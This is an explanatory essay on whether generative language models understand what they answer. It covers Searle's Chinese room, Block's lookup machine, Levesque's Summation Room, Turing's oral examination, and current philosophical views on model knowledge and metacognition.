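# Can a system understand if it does not know what it does not know? Pattern-matching, the Chinese room and reliability on new questions

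## The Chinese room and the two arguments about understanding

A generative model is a computer system trained to produce text or other data by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of language. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a model understands the questions it answers. Some critics say it cannot, because it does not know where its knowledge ends and does nothing to extend that knowledge. Others reply that a system whose answers are always right does understand, because understanding is nothing more than always giving right answers.

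In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a written conversation. The best-known objection to this proposal, now called the Turing test, is the Chinese room, which dates from 1980. Whether a system understands also matters in practice. Nobody can test a system on everything its users will ask, so anyone who relies on it for an unfamiliar question needs some reason to expect a correct answer.

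### The thought experiment

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People say the man did not eat the hamburger when asked, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could do the same because it had a "script", a store of general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how people understand it.

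Searle tested that conclusion by imagining what it would be like to do the program's work by hand:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. To him the characters are meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. The rules pick out symbols by shape alone.
3. A third batch arrives, with more English rules that tell Searle which Chinese symbols to hand back.
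4. The people outside have names for all this that Searle never learns. The three batches are the script, the story and the questions. The English rules are the program, and the symbols he hands back are the answers.
5. The same people also send in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers in the ordinary way.

In time the rules become so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His English answers seem just as good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so it does not understand the Chinese stories either.

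Searle's argument targets what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He does not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces his reasoning to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Together they imply that strong AI is false.

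Searle means his argument to cover every possible program, and uses Schank's only as an example. He writes that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer" will not be enough for understanding, because a person could follow them too and understand nothing. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German, but he holds that the computer understands nothing. He agrees that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do, but claims that running a program is never enough. If he is right, the Turing test fails as a test of understanding, because two systems can both pass it while only one understands.

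### The systems reply

The most common objection, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols, and as a whole it understands the story even though the man does not.

Searle responds by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does every calculation in his head, so that he no longer needs the room. The whole system is now inside him, yet he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. A defender of the systems reply might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle answers that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows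 only which squiggle comes after which. In his view, the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its inputs and outputs match a native speaker's, but the dispute is about whether such a match is enough.

Many philosophers reject the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands". David Cole and Ned Block compare the memoriser to a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head and the English speaker unaware of what the Chinese speaker knows. Jack Copeland points out that parts of a catcher's brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the catcher could not solve them. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* includes the objection of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another process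 that the first is running. The computer scientist Hector Levesque has questioned whether anyone could memorise a workable book without learning anything from it. The physicist Roger Penrose sides with Searle, finding it implausible that an understanding of Chinese could accompany the man's work without affecting his own consciousness.

The objections seriously weaken the rejoinder, but they prove less than some critics suppose. If the man's ignorance is poor evidence about the system, it gives little support to either the claim that the system understands or the claim that it does not. A defender of strong AI still has to give a positive reason for thinking that it does.

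### How a generative model answers a question

Programmers wrote the restaurant script that Schank's program used, but nobody writes the rules that a generative model follows. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how the model acquires these rules and then produces an answer.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

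To answer a question, the model takes the text of the question and computes a probability for each possible next token. After the story of the burned hamburger it might give "No" a probability of 0.9 and "He" 0.06, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. Software then chooses one, either by taking the most probable or by making a weighted random draw, and adds it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. For a question q and an answer made up of tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product

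P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, … wₙ₋₁).

We can conclude less about a model's ignorance from this design than people often assume. The model computes probabilities for any input, so it can always produce a continuation, but "I don't know" is also a continuation and can be the most probable one. An observer also can't read the model's uncertainty about a fact directly from these probabilities. "No" and "He did not" can begin the same answer, so a model may split its probability between them without being uncertain whether the man ate the hamburger.

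A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, and may not answer a question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses and people's ratings of its output. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter.

Most products also wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. The harness can treat part of the model's output as a command, run a search or calculation, and put the result into the model's next input. It can also store notes and documents outside the model and retrieve them later. In one comparison that Lin reports, a language model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim about whether "the system" understands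 is therefore unclear unless we know whether "the system" includes the harness.

No part of this process is a lookup table, which stores a ready answer for every input and computes nothing. Models do sometimes repeat passages of their training text, but according to Lin most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that Searle's room is persuasive because readers picture a fixed, hand-written rulebook whose symbols bear no relation to one another, and that learned models no longer fit this picture. Kim grants that the formal argument may still apply to learned models. Searle did say "whatever" principles, and a patient person could still carry out learned principles on paper.

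### The argument from gaps

A different argument against generative models starts from knowledge gaps, which are things a system does not know but would need to know to answer correctly. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people monitor their own uncertainty, which leads them to check a fact, look for more information or suspend judgement. They write that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that the models do not monitor their own knowledge. In their view, when a model produces the words "I'm not sure", the phrase does not reflect any internal signal of confidence.

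In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) consider exploration, or acting to gain information, essential to developing genuine understanding. Living things explore by intervening in the world, which tests their picture of it, whereas generative AI systems learn passively.

Critics also describe the models as pattern-matchers. Pattern-matching means producing an answer because it resembles past examples, without working it out from how the subject is organised. One example is an AI's picture of Manhattan, which the researcher Keyon Vafa discusses in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He says that the AI in effect rebuilt its map at every turn, and that AI memorises countless rules instead of forming the stable picture of the city one would hope for. This method usually works but occasionally fails. *Active Inference* (2026) lists both the lack of a genuine world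 model and difficulty with novel scenarios among the limitations of generative AI.

None of these works states the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. To understand a subject, a system must know where its own knowledge of the subject ends.
2. It must also seek out what is missing.
3. Current generative models do neither.
4. Therefore current generative models do not understand.
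5. A system that does not understand a subject will fail on new kinds of question about it, meaning questions that differ from its training and test questions in a way that matters to the answer, and not only in wording.
6. Therefore current generative models will fail on new kinds of question.

The fifth premise is appealing because a system that relies on similarity to past examples has little basis for answering questions unlike them. If it also cannot tell when a question is unlike them, it will answer in the same confident tone and give its user a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact.

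### The argument from answers

The opposing argument begins with the way people judge one another. Nobody inspects a colleague's brain before deciding that the colleague understands long division. Searle discusses this point as the other minds reply, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, applies it to the room. If the system shows every sign of being able to understand Chinese, Kurzweil wrote in 2002, then it does understand Chinese. In premises:

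1. People credit one another with understanding on the evidence of what others say and do.
2. A system whose answers are right across the board supplies all the evidence of this kind that anyone could ask for. "Across the board" includes follow-up questions, new kinds of question and questions about what the system does not know.
3. If no possible answer could distinguish the system from one that understands, there is no further difference for the word "understanding" to mark.
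4. Therefore a system whose answers are right across the board understands.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The first two show at most that an observer would be entitled to credit the system with understanding, and Turing went no further than that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes. Searle objects to the third premise. For him, the issue is what people attribute to one another when they attribute understanding, not how they know that others have it.

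The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that to be really good at predicting the next word "you have to understand what's being said." This sounds like the argument from answers, but it treats understanding as the cause of good answers, something inside the system that training forces it to develop. The argument from answers does not require any such internal cause. The writer Robert Wright takes a similar position to Hinton's in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. He defines understanding as information processing that works in broadly the way human brains do when people understand, so the inner workings count as well as the answers.

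The argument from answers is also conditional. It implies that a system understands if it answers all questions correctly, but it doesn't cover a system that has only been shown to be right on the questions someone happened to try.

### Why the argument from gaps is not Searle's

The Chinese room and the argument from gaps both lead to the conclusion that computers do not understand, but the second is not an updated version of the first. By stipulation, the room's Chinese answers match a native speaker's, even when the speaker would say "I don't know" or ask for more information. If someone outside asks for the name of the waitress in the hamburger story, the room's answer must be the same as a native speaker's, that the story does not give it.

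In some later versions of the thought experiment, the room's answers differ from those its operator would give. Cole observes that a room able to pass an unrestricted Turing test must answer questions such as "What did you have for breakfast?", and that the answers would not be Searle's. In *Searle's Inside Man*, Zinbiel gives the room a second slot, for English. When someone asks in Chinese whether the room knows what the conversation has been about, the reply is "Of course I know". The same question in English goes to the operator, who had not realised there was a conversation.

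Searle would still deny that this room understands, and changing the program would not change his mind. A programmer could add a gap representation, an internal state that tracks whether the system knows something and that can affect what it does, but this would only give the operator a few more rules about a few more shapes. Searle also considered putting the room inside a robot, so that some of the incoming symbols come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move the robot's arms and legs. The system could then go and look for what it lacks. Searle replied that, as the operator inside the robot, he would still be following rules and would still understand nothing. A system could therefore do everything that the first two premises of the argument from gaps require, and Searle would still deny that it understands.

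Evidence also bears on the two arguments differently. The room answers as well as a native speaker, so Searle's argument predicts no failure on new questions, and no test result can count against it. The argument from gaps does predict failure, and its third premise is a claim about how existing systems work. If researchers find internal states that track what a model knows and shape its answers, part of that premise is false. If a model without such states reliably answers new kinds of question, one of the other premises must be false, because either systems can succeed without understanding or they can understand without knowing their gaps.

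Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" to mean the substitution of plausible language for the evaluation of evidence, and they hold that it persists even when a model's answers are accurate and its confidence matches its accuracy. Test results therefore cannot refute this thesis, just as they cannot refute Searle's, but they can count against the claim that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues state that claim more strongly than the evidence allows. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, reviewed the research and concluded that people and models sometimes look quite alike in their metacognition, though many differences remain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, rates the evidence on models' self-knowledge as growing in studies of behaviour and sparse in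 studies of models' internals. The third premise is therefore an open question.

Anyone judging a particular system must therefore choose a standard for the word "understand", since the same record of answers can meet one standard and fail another. They must also judge whether the system's correct answers carry over to new kinds of question, whether it represents its knowledge gaps, whether it signals them by abstention (declining to answer, or saying that it does not know), and whether it explores to fill them. Finally, they must decide how far to trust its answer to a question unlike any in its tests. That decision need not depend on whether the system counts as understanding. By Searle's standard the room understands nothing, yet a person with a question in Chinese could rely on it as much as on a native speaker.

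## Deciding whether correct answers are enough

The argument from answers applies to a system that answers every question correctly, but nobody has ever been able to examine one. A judge has only a finite record of questions and answers, and must infer what kind of process produced it. Several very different processes could produce the same record, and some of them look nothing like understanding.

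### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The interrogator tries to tell which is the woman, and the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

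A machine can do well at this game without answering correctly. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. The interrogator could identify a machine that always added correctly, so Turing expected a machine programmed for the game to make deliberate mistakes. Passing is evidence that the machine resembles a person, which is of limited use to someone who wants to rely on its answers.

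Turing also describes a version without the second player, where the interrogator questions a single witness. He says examiners often use this form, the *viva voce* or oral examination, to discover whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imagined witness has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

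Someone who had memorised a commentary on the poem might manage the first answer. The later questions depend on what the witness has just said, so preparing for them would mean preparing for every turn the conversation could take. Turing was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and that merely signalling emotions was "an easy contrivance". Turing doubted that Jefferson would use that phrase for a machine that could keep up answers like these. He added that anyone who says you must be a machine to know that it thinks should, to be consistent, say the same about other people.

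Rapaport observes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that language models usually face the oral form of the test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". A person who accepts the AI-written summary above a page of search results has in effect given the system a pass after one friendly exchange. An expert who looks for its weaknesses may fail the same system. An afternoon of hostile questions can therefore provide stronger evidence than the satisfaction of millions of users.

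### The machine that stores every conversation

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would survive even hostile questioning but that, in his view, has no intelligence at all. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition covers the questions an examiner might have asked as well as those actually asked, much like the argument from answers.

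Block's machine works like this:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A large and clever team goes through all of them.
2. The team keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To give that party a definite personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
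4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine is a lookup table for whole conversations. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones seems to be a genius, but anyone who finds out how he does it stops admiring his chess.

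If Block is right, the third premise of the argument from answers is false, because two systems that cannot be told apart by their answers may still produce those answers differently. But unlike Searle, he has no general objection to intelligent computers. He expects that if people ever build one, they will give it ways of learning and solving problems, so its intelligence will be its own.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* responds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine does have one outward defect, since its conversation must stop when the stored strings run out. Block replies that people stop too, since nobody could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. He concedes that people might be able to go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, and that his machine could not. But he says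 that describing people this way requires talking about their internal mechanisms, which the definition he is attacking was supposed to avoid.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of that length, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

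That answer works against the third premise, which is a claim of this kind. It matters less to someone judging an actual system, who can rule out any explanation that requires more storage than the universe contains. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tries to reconcile Block's objection with the widespread feeling that passing the test would be impressive. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a questioner asks unpredictable questions until the chance that the other side is bluffing becomes negligible. Shieber estimated that even a lookup table the size of the universe could not cover a full minute of conversation.

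Anyone who defends the test in this way has accepted part of Block's view. Block makes this point about a proposal to define intelligence as giving sensible answers without an impossible amount of search. Such a definition puts a condition on the internal process, so the answers become evidence about that process and no longer establish intelligence by themselves.

### The Summation Room

Levesque's 2009 paper *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* uses the size of such tables against Searle. Searle says he could memorise the rulebook for Chinese and still understand no Chinese. Levesque points out that this depends on the book. Someone who memorised a manual for translating between Chinese and English, with plenty of examples, would learn Chinese. Searle needs a book that would let him produce perfect Chinese without learning any, and Levesque claims no such book can exist. Nobody knows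 what a complete rulebook for Chinese would contain, so Levesque argues the point with addition instead.

In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums, using Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the last number leads to a single entry, which is the sum. Everyone can agree that this person is looking up answers and not adding, even after memorising the whole book.

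Book B contains a table with ten rows and ten columns, and four short procedures:

- **PROC1** takes two digits and finds the two-digit entry where their row and column meet. For 8 and 6 the entry is 14.
- **PROC2** takes a digit N and a three-digit number ABC. It applies PROC1 to N and C to get PQ, then to P and B to get RS, then to A and R to get UV. The result is VSQ.
- **PROC3** takes a three-digit starting number and a column of digits. It applies PROC2 to the starting number and the first digit, then to the result and the second digit, and so on down the column.
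- **PROC4** begins with the rightmost column and the starting number 000. It applies PROC3, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the other two, with a 0 in front, to the next column. At the leftmost column it writes down all three digits.

Suppose the list is only 478, 256 and 389. The digits in the right-hand column are 8, 6 and 9. After the first two, the running total is 014. PROC2 then has to combine 9 with 014. The table gives 13 for 9 and 4, so Q is 3 and P is 1. It gives 02 for 1 and 1, so S is 2 and R is 0. It gives 00 for 0 and 0, so V is 0, and the new total is 023. The whole calculation looks like this:

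| Column | Starting number | Digits | Running total | Written down | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 000 | 8, 6, 9 | 008, 014, 023 | 3 | 002 |
| Middle | 002 | 7, 5, 8 | 009, 014, 022 | 2 | 002 |
| Left | 002 | 4, 2, 3 | 006, 008, 011 | 011 | none |

The answer is 01123, or 1,123, which is correct. Getting it takes 27 uses of the small table. A full list of twenty ten-digit numbers takes 600, because the list has 200 digits and PROC2 uses the table three times for each. Levesque says that a person who memorises Book B has learnt to add. Most people learnt to add at school in much the same way.

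Book A, by contrast, needs an entry for every possible list. There are 10¹⁰ choices for each of the twenty numbers, so it needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque assumes, each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A partial Book A would not help. Levesque considers one that holds 10²⁰ answers, about the most that anyone could store in 2009, and marks every other sum as unknown. It covers one list in 10¹⁸⁰. If someone had tried a billion random lists every second since the universe began, the chance that any of them was in the book would be less than one in 10¹⁵³.

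The same 10²⁰ entries would be enough for a simpler task, adding two ten-digit numbers. There are exactly 10²⁰ pairs of such numbers, so a device could store all their sums and never add anything. Levesque grants this, writing that "size matters", and says that a person who somehow memorised all the sums would still not know how to add. A perfect record on a task this small doesn't show that the system can add.

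A large table doesn't rule out addition either. Levesque imagines a Book C that uses the device with 10²⁰ stored sums to add a list of twenty numbers one at a time, with instructions for carrying. He counts this as adding in base 10¹⁰ instead of base 10. Books B and C differ from Book A because they break a problem into parts and combine the results, so a small change adapts them to lists of any length. Strictly, a person with Book B knows only how to add lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says we credit that person with knowing how to add as a "courtesy", because we can see how easily the method extends.

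He concludes that any procedure that could really exist, uses no outside source and always gives the right sum would deserve to be called addition, however odd it looked. Multiplication is a precedent, because nobody denies that two methods that look quite different are both multiplication. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while a method published in 1962 takes about n^1.58.

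This is convincing for sums, but it doesn't fully answer Searle. Levesque accepts that someone who has memorised Book B may never realise that the symbols are numbers. This hardly matters for addition, because getting from the numerals to the right numeral is most of what we mean by adding. But Searle can still argue, as he does with the word "hamburger", that handling a symbol correctly is not the same as knowing what it refers to. The Summation Room shows that a system can't give exact answers to a large range of questions without a real method, but whether having that method is the same as understanding is still in dispute.

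### From sums to sentences

The same kind of counting applies to generative models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of twenty tokens. A large model has roughly 10¹² parameters (weights), or one for every 10⁸⁸ strings, so it can't hold a separate answer for each string. Most questions people type into chatbots are longer than twenty tokens.

But nearly all of those strings are nonsense that nobody will type, so a system needs no prepared answers to them. If Block's arbitrary figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences were right, there would be only a thousand sentences for each parameter. At a hundred bytes each, the answers would fill 10¹⁷ bytes, which is far more than the model could hold, but a large company could store them. A lookup table for single short questions is therefore less absurd than the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ makes it seem.

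Follow-up questions quickly increase the number of sequences a lookup table would have to cover. On the same assumption, there are 10³⁰ sequences of two sentences and 10¹⁰⁵ sequences of seven, which is already more than Levesque's generous count of atoms. Turing's oral examination is therefore much better evidence against a lookup table than a list of unconnected questions. A published test is even weaker evidence than such a list, because ten thousand questions and their answers fit in a small file. If they were in the training text, the model could have got a perfect score by storing every one.

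The argument's more serious weakness is that it rules out only exact lookup. A system can also answer a new question by giving the answer to a similar one. This almost always fails with sums. If the nearest stored list to 478, 256 and 389 is 478, 256 and 388, copying its answer gives 1,122, which is wrong. It works more often with language. A system that has seen the story of the burned hamburger can answer "No" when someone asks whether a man ate the steak that came to his table burned, and it will probably be right. Now suppose the man has eaten nothing all day, storms out with the steak in his hand and finishes it on the way home. The story is still very similar to the old one, but the correct answer is "Yes".

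Levesque thinks it "ludicrous" to suppose that anyone could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese if they can't fake adding a list of numbers. A conversation does have far more possible inputs, but it also has far more acceptable replies, whereas each list of numbers has only one correct sum. Simple tricks can exploit that wider choice of replies. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. To "My father is afraid of everybody" it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

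Block suggests a smaller version of his own machine, with a small number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's for everything else. He thinks it might do as well in a Turing test as many people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Counting can't rule out a machine like this. It shows that a generative model must generalise from what it has stored, but not whether the generalisation follows the structure of the subject or only the question's surface form. Answering that requires experiments, including some on networks that learn to add.

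The counting argument doesn't apply to another of Block's examples. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It stores no answers, and it could go on for years by solving the same equations again. Block is inclined to say that this computer isn't intelligent either, though he admits the point "takes some discussion". The intuition is weaker here than with the stored conversations. The simulation contains a counterpart of everything that happens in the person's brain, and some philosophers would say this is enough for thought.

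### What philosophers now grant to language models

Philosophers still disagree about how much to conclude from a language model's success. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a split between those who credit the models with human-like capacities and those who see "shallow pattern matching". They trace this split to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are, so better scores alone are unlikely to end it.

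Cappelen and Dever (2025) go furthest in *Going Whole Hog*, defending what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks for the capital of France and correctly answers that it is Paris. They then argue that having some mental capacities implies having others. A system that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about the topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. On this argument, ChatGPT has most of what people ordinarily mean by a mind.

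Many critics will reject the first step, because whether ChatGPT understands the question is the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also learn about one another's minds by observation, without first settling on a theory of mind. They present their links as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn, not as true by definition. This makes their argument less vulnerable to Block's machine than the argument from answers is, because discovering that a system ran on stored conversations could count as such evidence.

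They also warn against what they call the Performance–Existence Fallacy, which is inferring from a system's mistakes that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would be just as wrong to deny that people have minds because people can't remember what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to critics who treat every hallucination as proof that a system has no mind. But it doesn't reassure someone who needs a correct answer, because something can have a mind and still be unreliable, as a small child would be at checking the dose of a medicine.

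The philosopher L.A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim take a more cautious view. They attribute "instrumental knowledge" to language models, which a system can have by reliably producing true or appropriate answers. They leave open whether the models also have the "worldly" knowledge that people have, because a model that succeeds at a task may have picked up the task's structure, which may reflect causes in the real world. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that this treats the models as agents when they are only models. Similarly, a tide table gives the right time for high water, but only the people who made it know about the sea.

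Instrumental knowledge may be enough for someone who has to rely on a system, just as a tide table is enough for a sailor. The term is useful because it lets people agree that a system gives reliable answers while still disagreeing about its mind. Whether a system has instrumental knowledge depends on whether it answers reliably, and therefore on which questions it can answer.

Others think correct answers can never be enough, because understanding requires conscious experience or contact with the world. In Nonzero, Robert Wright says that if understanding includes the experience of understanding, we may never know whether an AI has it. He thinks the demand for contact is easier to meet. A model connected to a camera can identify an apple, say it is a fruit and suggest desserts that use it, so it links the word to the thing as well as to other words. This would not satisfy people who think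 a system must act on the world as well as observe it.

Some researchers have recently looked for a position between these. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, write that language models appear to have some understanding of language, and image-recognition systems some understanding of objects and scenes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that discoveries about how models work internally make it increasingly hard to hold that the models merely imitate linguistic patterns. They add that the discoveries support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Like Block, they think the process that produces the answers also has to be explained.

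### What a record of correct answers supports

Correct answers are evidence of a general method to the extent that the system would probably have failed without one. Suppose a system gets a perfect score. It might work out its answers and always get them right, or it might rely on similarity to past cases and get each question right with probability s. If the questions are independent, a run of n correct answers is (1/s)ⁿ times as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

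With familiar questions, a system that relies on likeness might be right 99 per cent of the time. A hundred correct answers then favour the first explanation by a factor of only about 2.7. With questions designed so that the most similar past case gives the wrong answer about half the time, s is 0.5, and ten correct answers favour the first explanation by a factor of 1,024. An examiner can therefore learn far more from ten of these questions than from a hundred familiar ones. Nobody knows s exactly, since it depends on what was in the training text and on what the system treats as similar.

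Correct answers give the strongest evidence of understanding when the examiner writes new questions, follows up on the replies, and changes details that affect the answer while leaving the wording much the same. Strict marking also helps, because if a vague or roughly right reply earns full marks, a system can do well by pattern-matching alone, as Weizenbaum's program did with its users.

The examiner also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Levesque allows the person in the Summation Room pencil and paper, but not a calculator or a phone call to a friend. By this rule, a language model that writes out its working is still adding, while one whose harness sends the sum to a calculator is not. For someone who only wants the right total, the calculator is an improvement. But the track record then belongs to the model and harness together, and it is not evidence of how either would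 perform without the calculator.

Under these conditions, a long run of correct answers is good evidence that a system has a competence covering the kind of question the examiner asked. On Cappelen and Dever's view that is enough for knowledge, and Paul and Yildirim would at least call it instrumental knowledge. Searle would say it shows nothing about understanding. On all three views, more correct answers of the same kind would not by themselves show that the competence extends to a new kind of question. For example, a person who has memorised Book B could add lists correctly for years and then receive one with a minus sign in front of a number. The book has no rule for that sign, and a person who ignored it would give a wrong sum as quickly as the right ones.

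## Deciding whether understanding requires knowing what one does not know

The person who ignored the minus sign followed Levesque's Book B correctly but did not notice that its rules did not cover the problem. According to the first premise of the argument from gaps, this person does not understand sums, because anyone who understands a subject knows where their knowledge of it ends. Philosophers have discussed similar ideas since ancient Greece, though usually about wisdom or knowledge rather than understanding.

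### Socrates and the transparency of understanding

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the jury how he came to question the people of Athens. His friend Chaerephon had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess said no one was. Socrates did not think he was wise, so he looked for someone wiser. He questioned a politician with a reputation for wisdom and concluded that neither of them knew anything worthwhile. Socrates decided he was slightly wiser because, unlike the politician, he did not think he knew something worthwhile.

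Socrates then questioned poets, who could not explain their own poems, and craftsmen, who knew many things that he did not. Because the craftsmen were good at their crafts, they thought they were wise about the most important matters too, and Socrates judged that this mistake outweighed their skill. But he never denied that a craftsman who overestimates himself still knows his craft. The story supports the view that wisdom requires knowing one's limits, but it gives no reason to think that every kind of understanding requires this.

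The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2001 that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands" (quoted in Grimm's *Understanding and Transparency*, 2015). She thinks people can know something without knowing that they know it, because a belief has to be true to count as knowledge, and nobody can confirm that by reflection alone. Understanding, on her view, means seeing how pieces of information fit together, and people are directly aware of what they see in this way. Philosophers call such a state transparent to the person in it.

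Even if Zagzebski is right, the first premise does not follow. She claims that people who understand something can tell that they do, while the premise is that they can tell what they are missing. Someone might understand how vaccines work, know that they do, and still overestimate how much they know about side effects. Her transparency claim also does not cover people who fail to understand, who may be just as sure of themselves as those who understand.

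### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Stephen Grimm, one of Zagzebski's main critics, argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) that people cannot always tell whether they understand. He imagines you opening a refrigerator and finding the light off and the inside warm. You notice that the cord is unplugged and think you understand why the refrigerator stopped. But perhaps a short circuit stopped it, and someone unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. In that case you do not understand why it stopped, though you think you do.

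A defender of transparency could say that you still understand that refrigerators stop without electricity. Grimm answers that this too is a claim about the world, which reflection alone cannot confirm. He allows that people's understanding of concepts may be transparent, but his objection concerns the understanding of natural events, which he considers the central case.

On Grimm's own account, to understand something is to grasp what depends on what. Suppose someone in a coffee shop nudges a table with their knee and a cup spills. You understand why it spilled if you can pick out the nudge as the cause, and not the music, the time of day or the colour of the cup. Grimm compares this to having a map of causes whose values can change. You must be able to work out what would have happened if the knee had not moved, or if the music had been louder, and not just accept the map because an expert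 says it is accurate.

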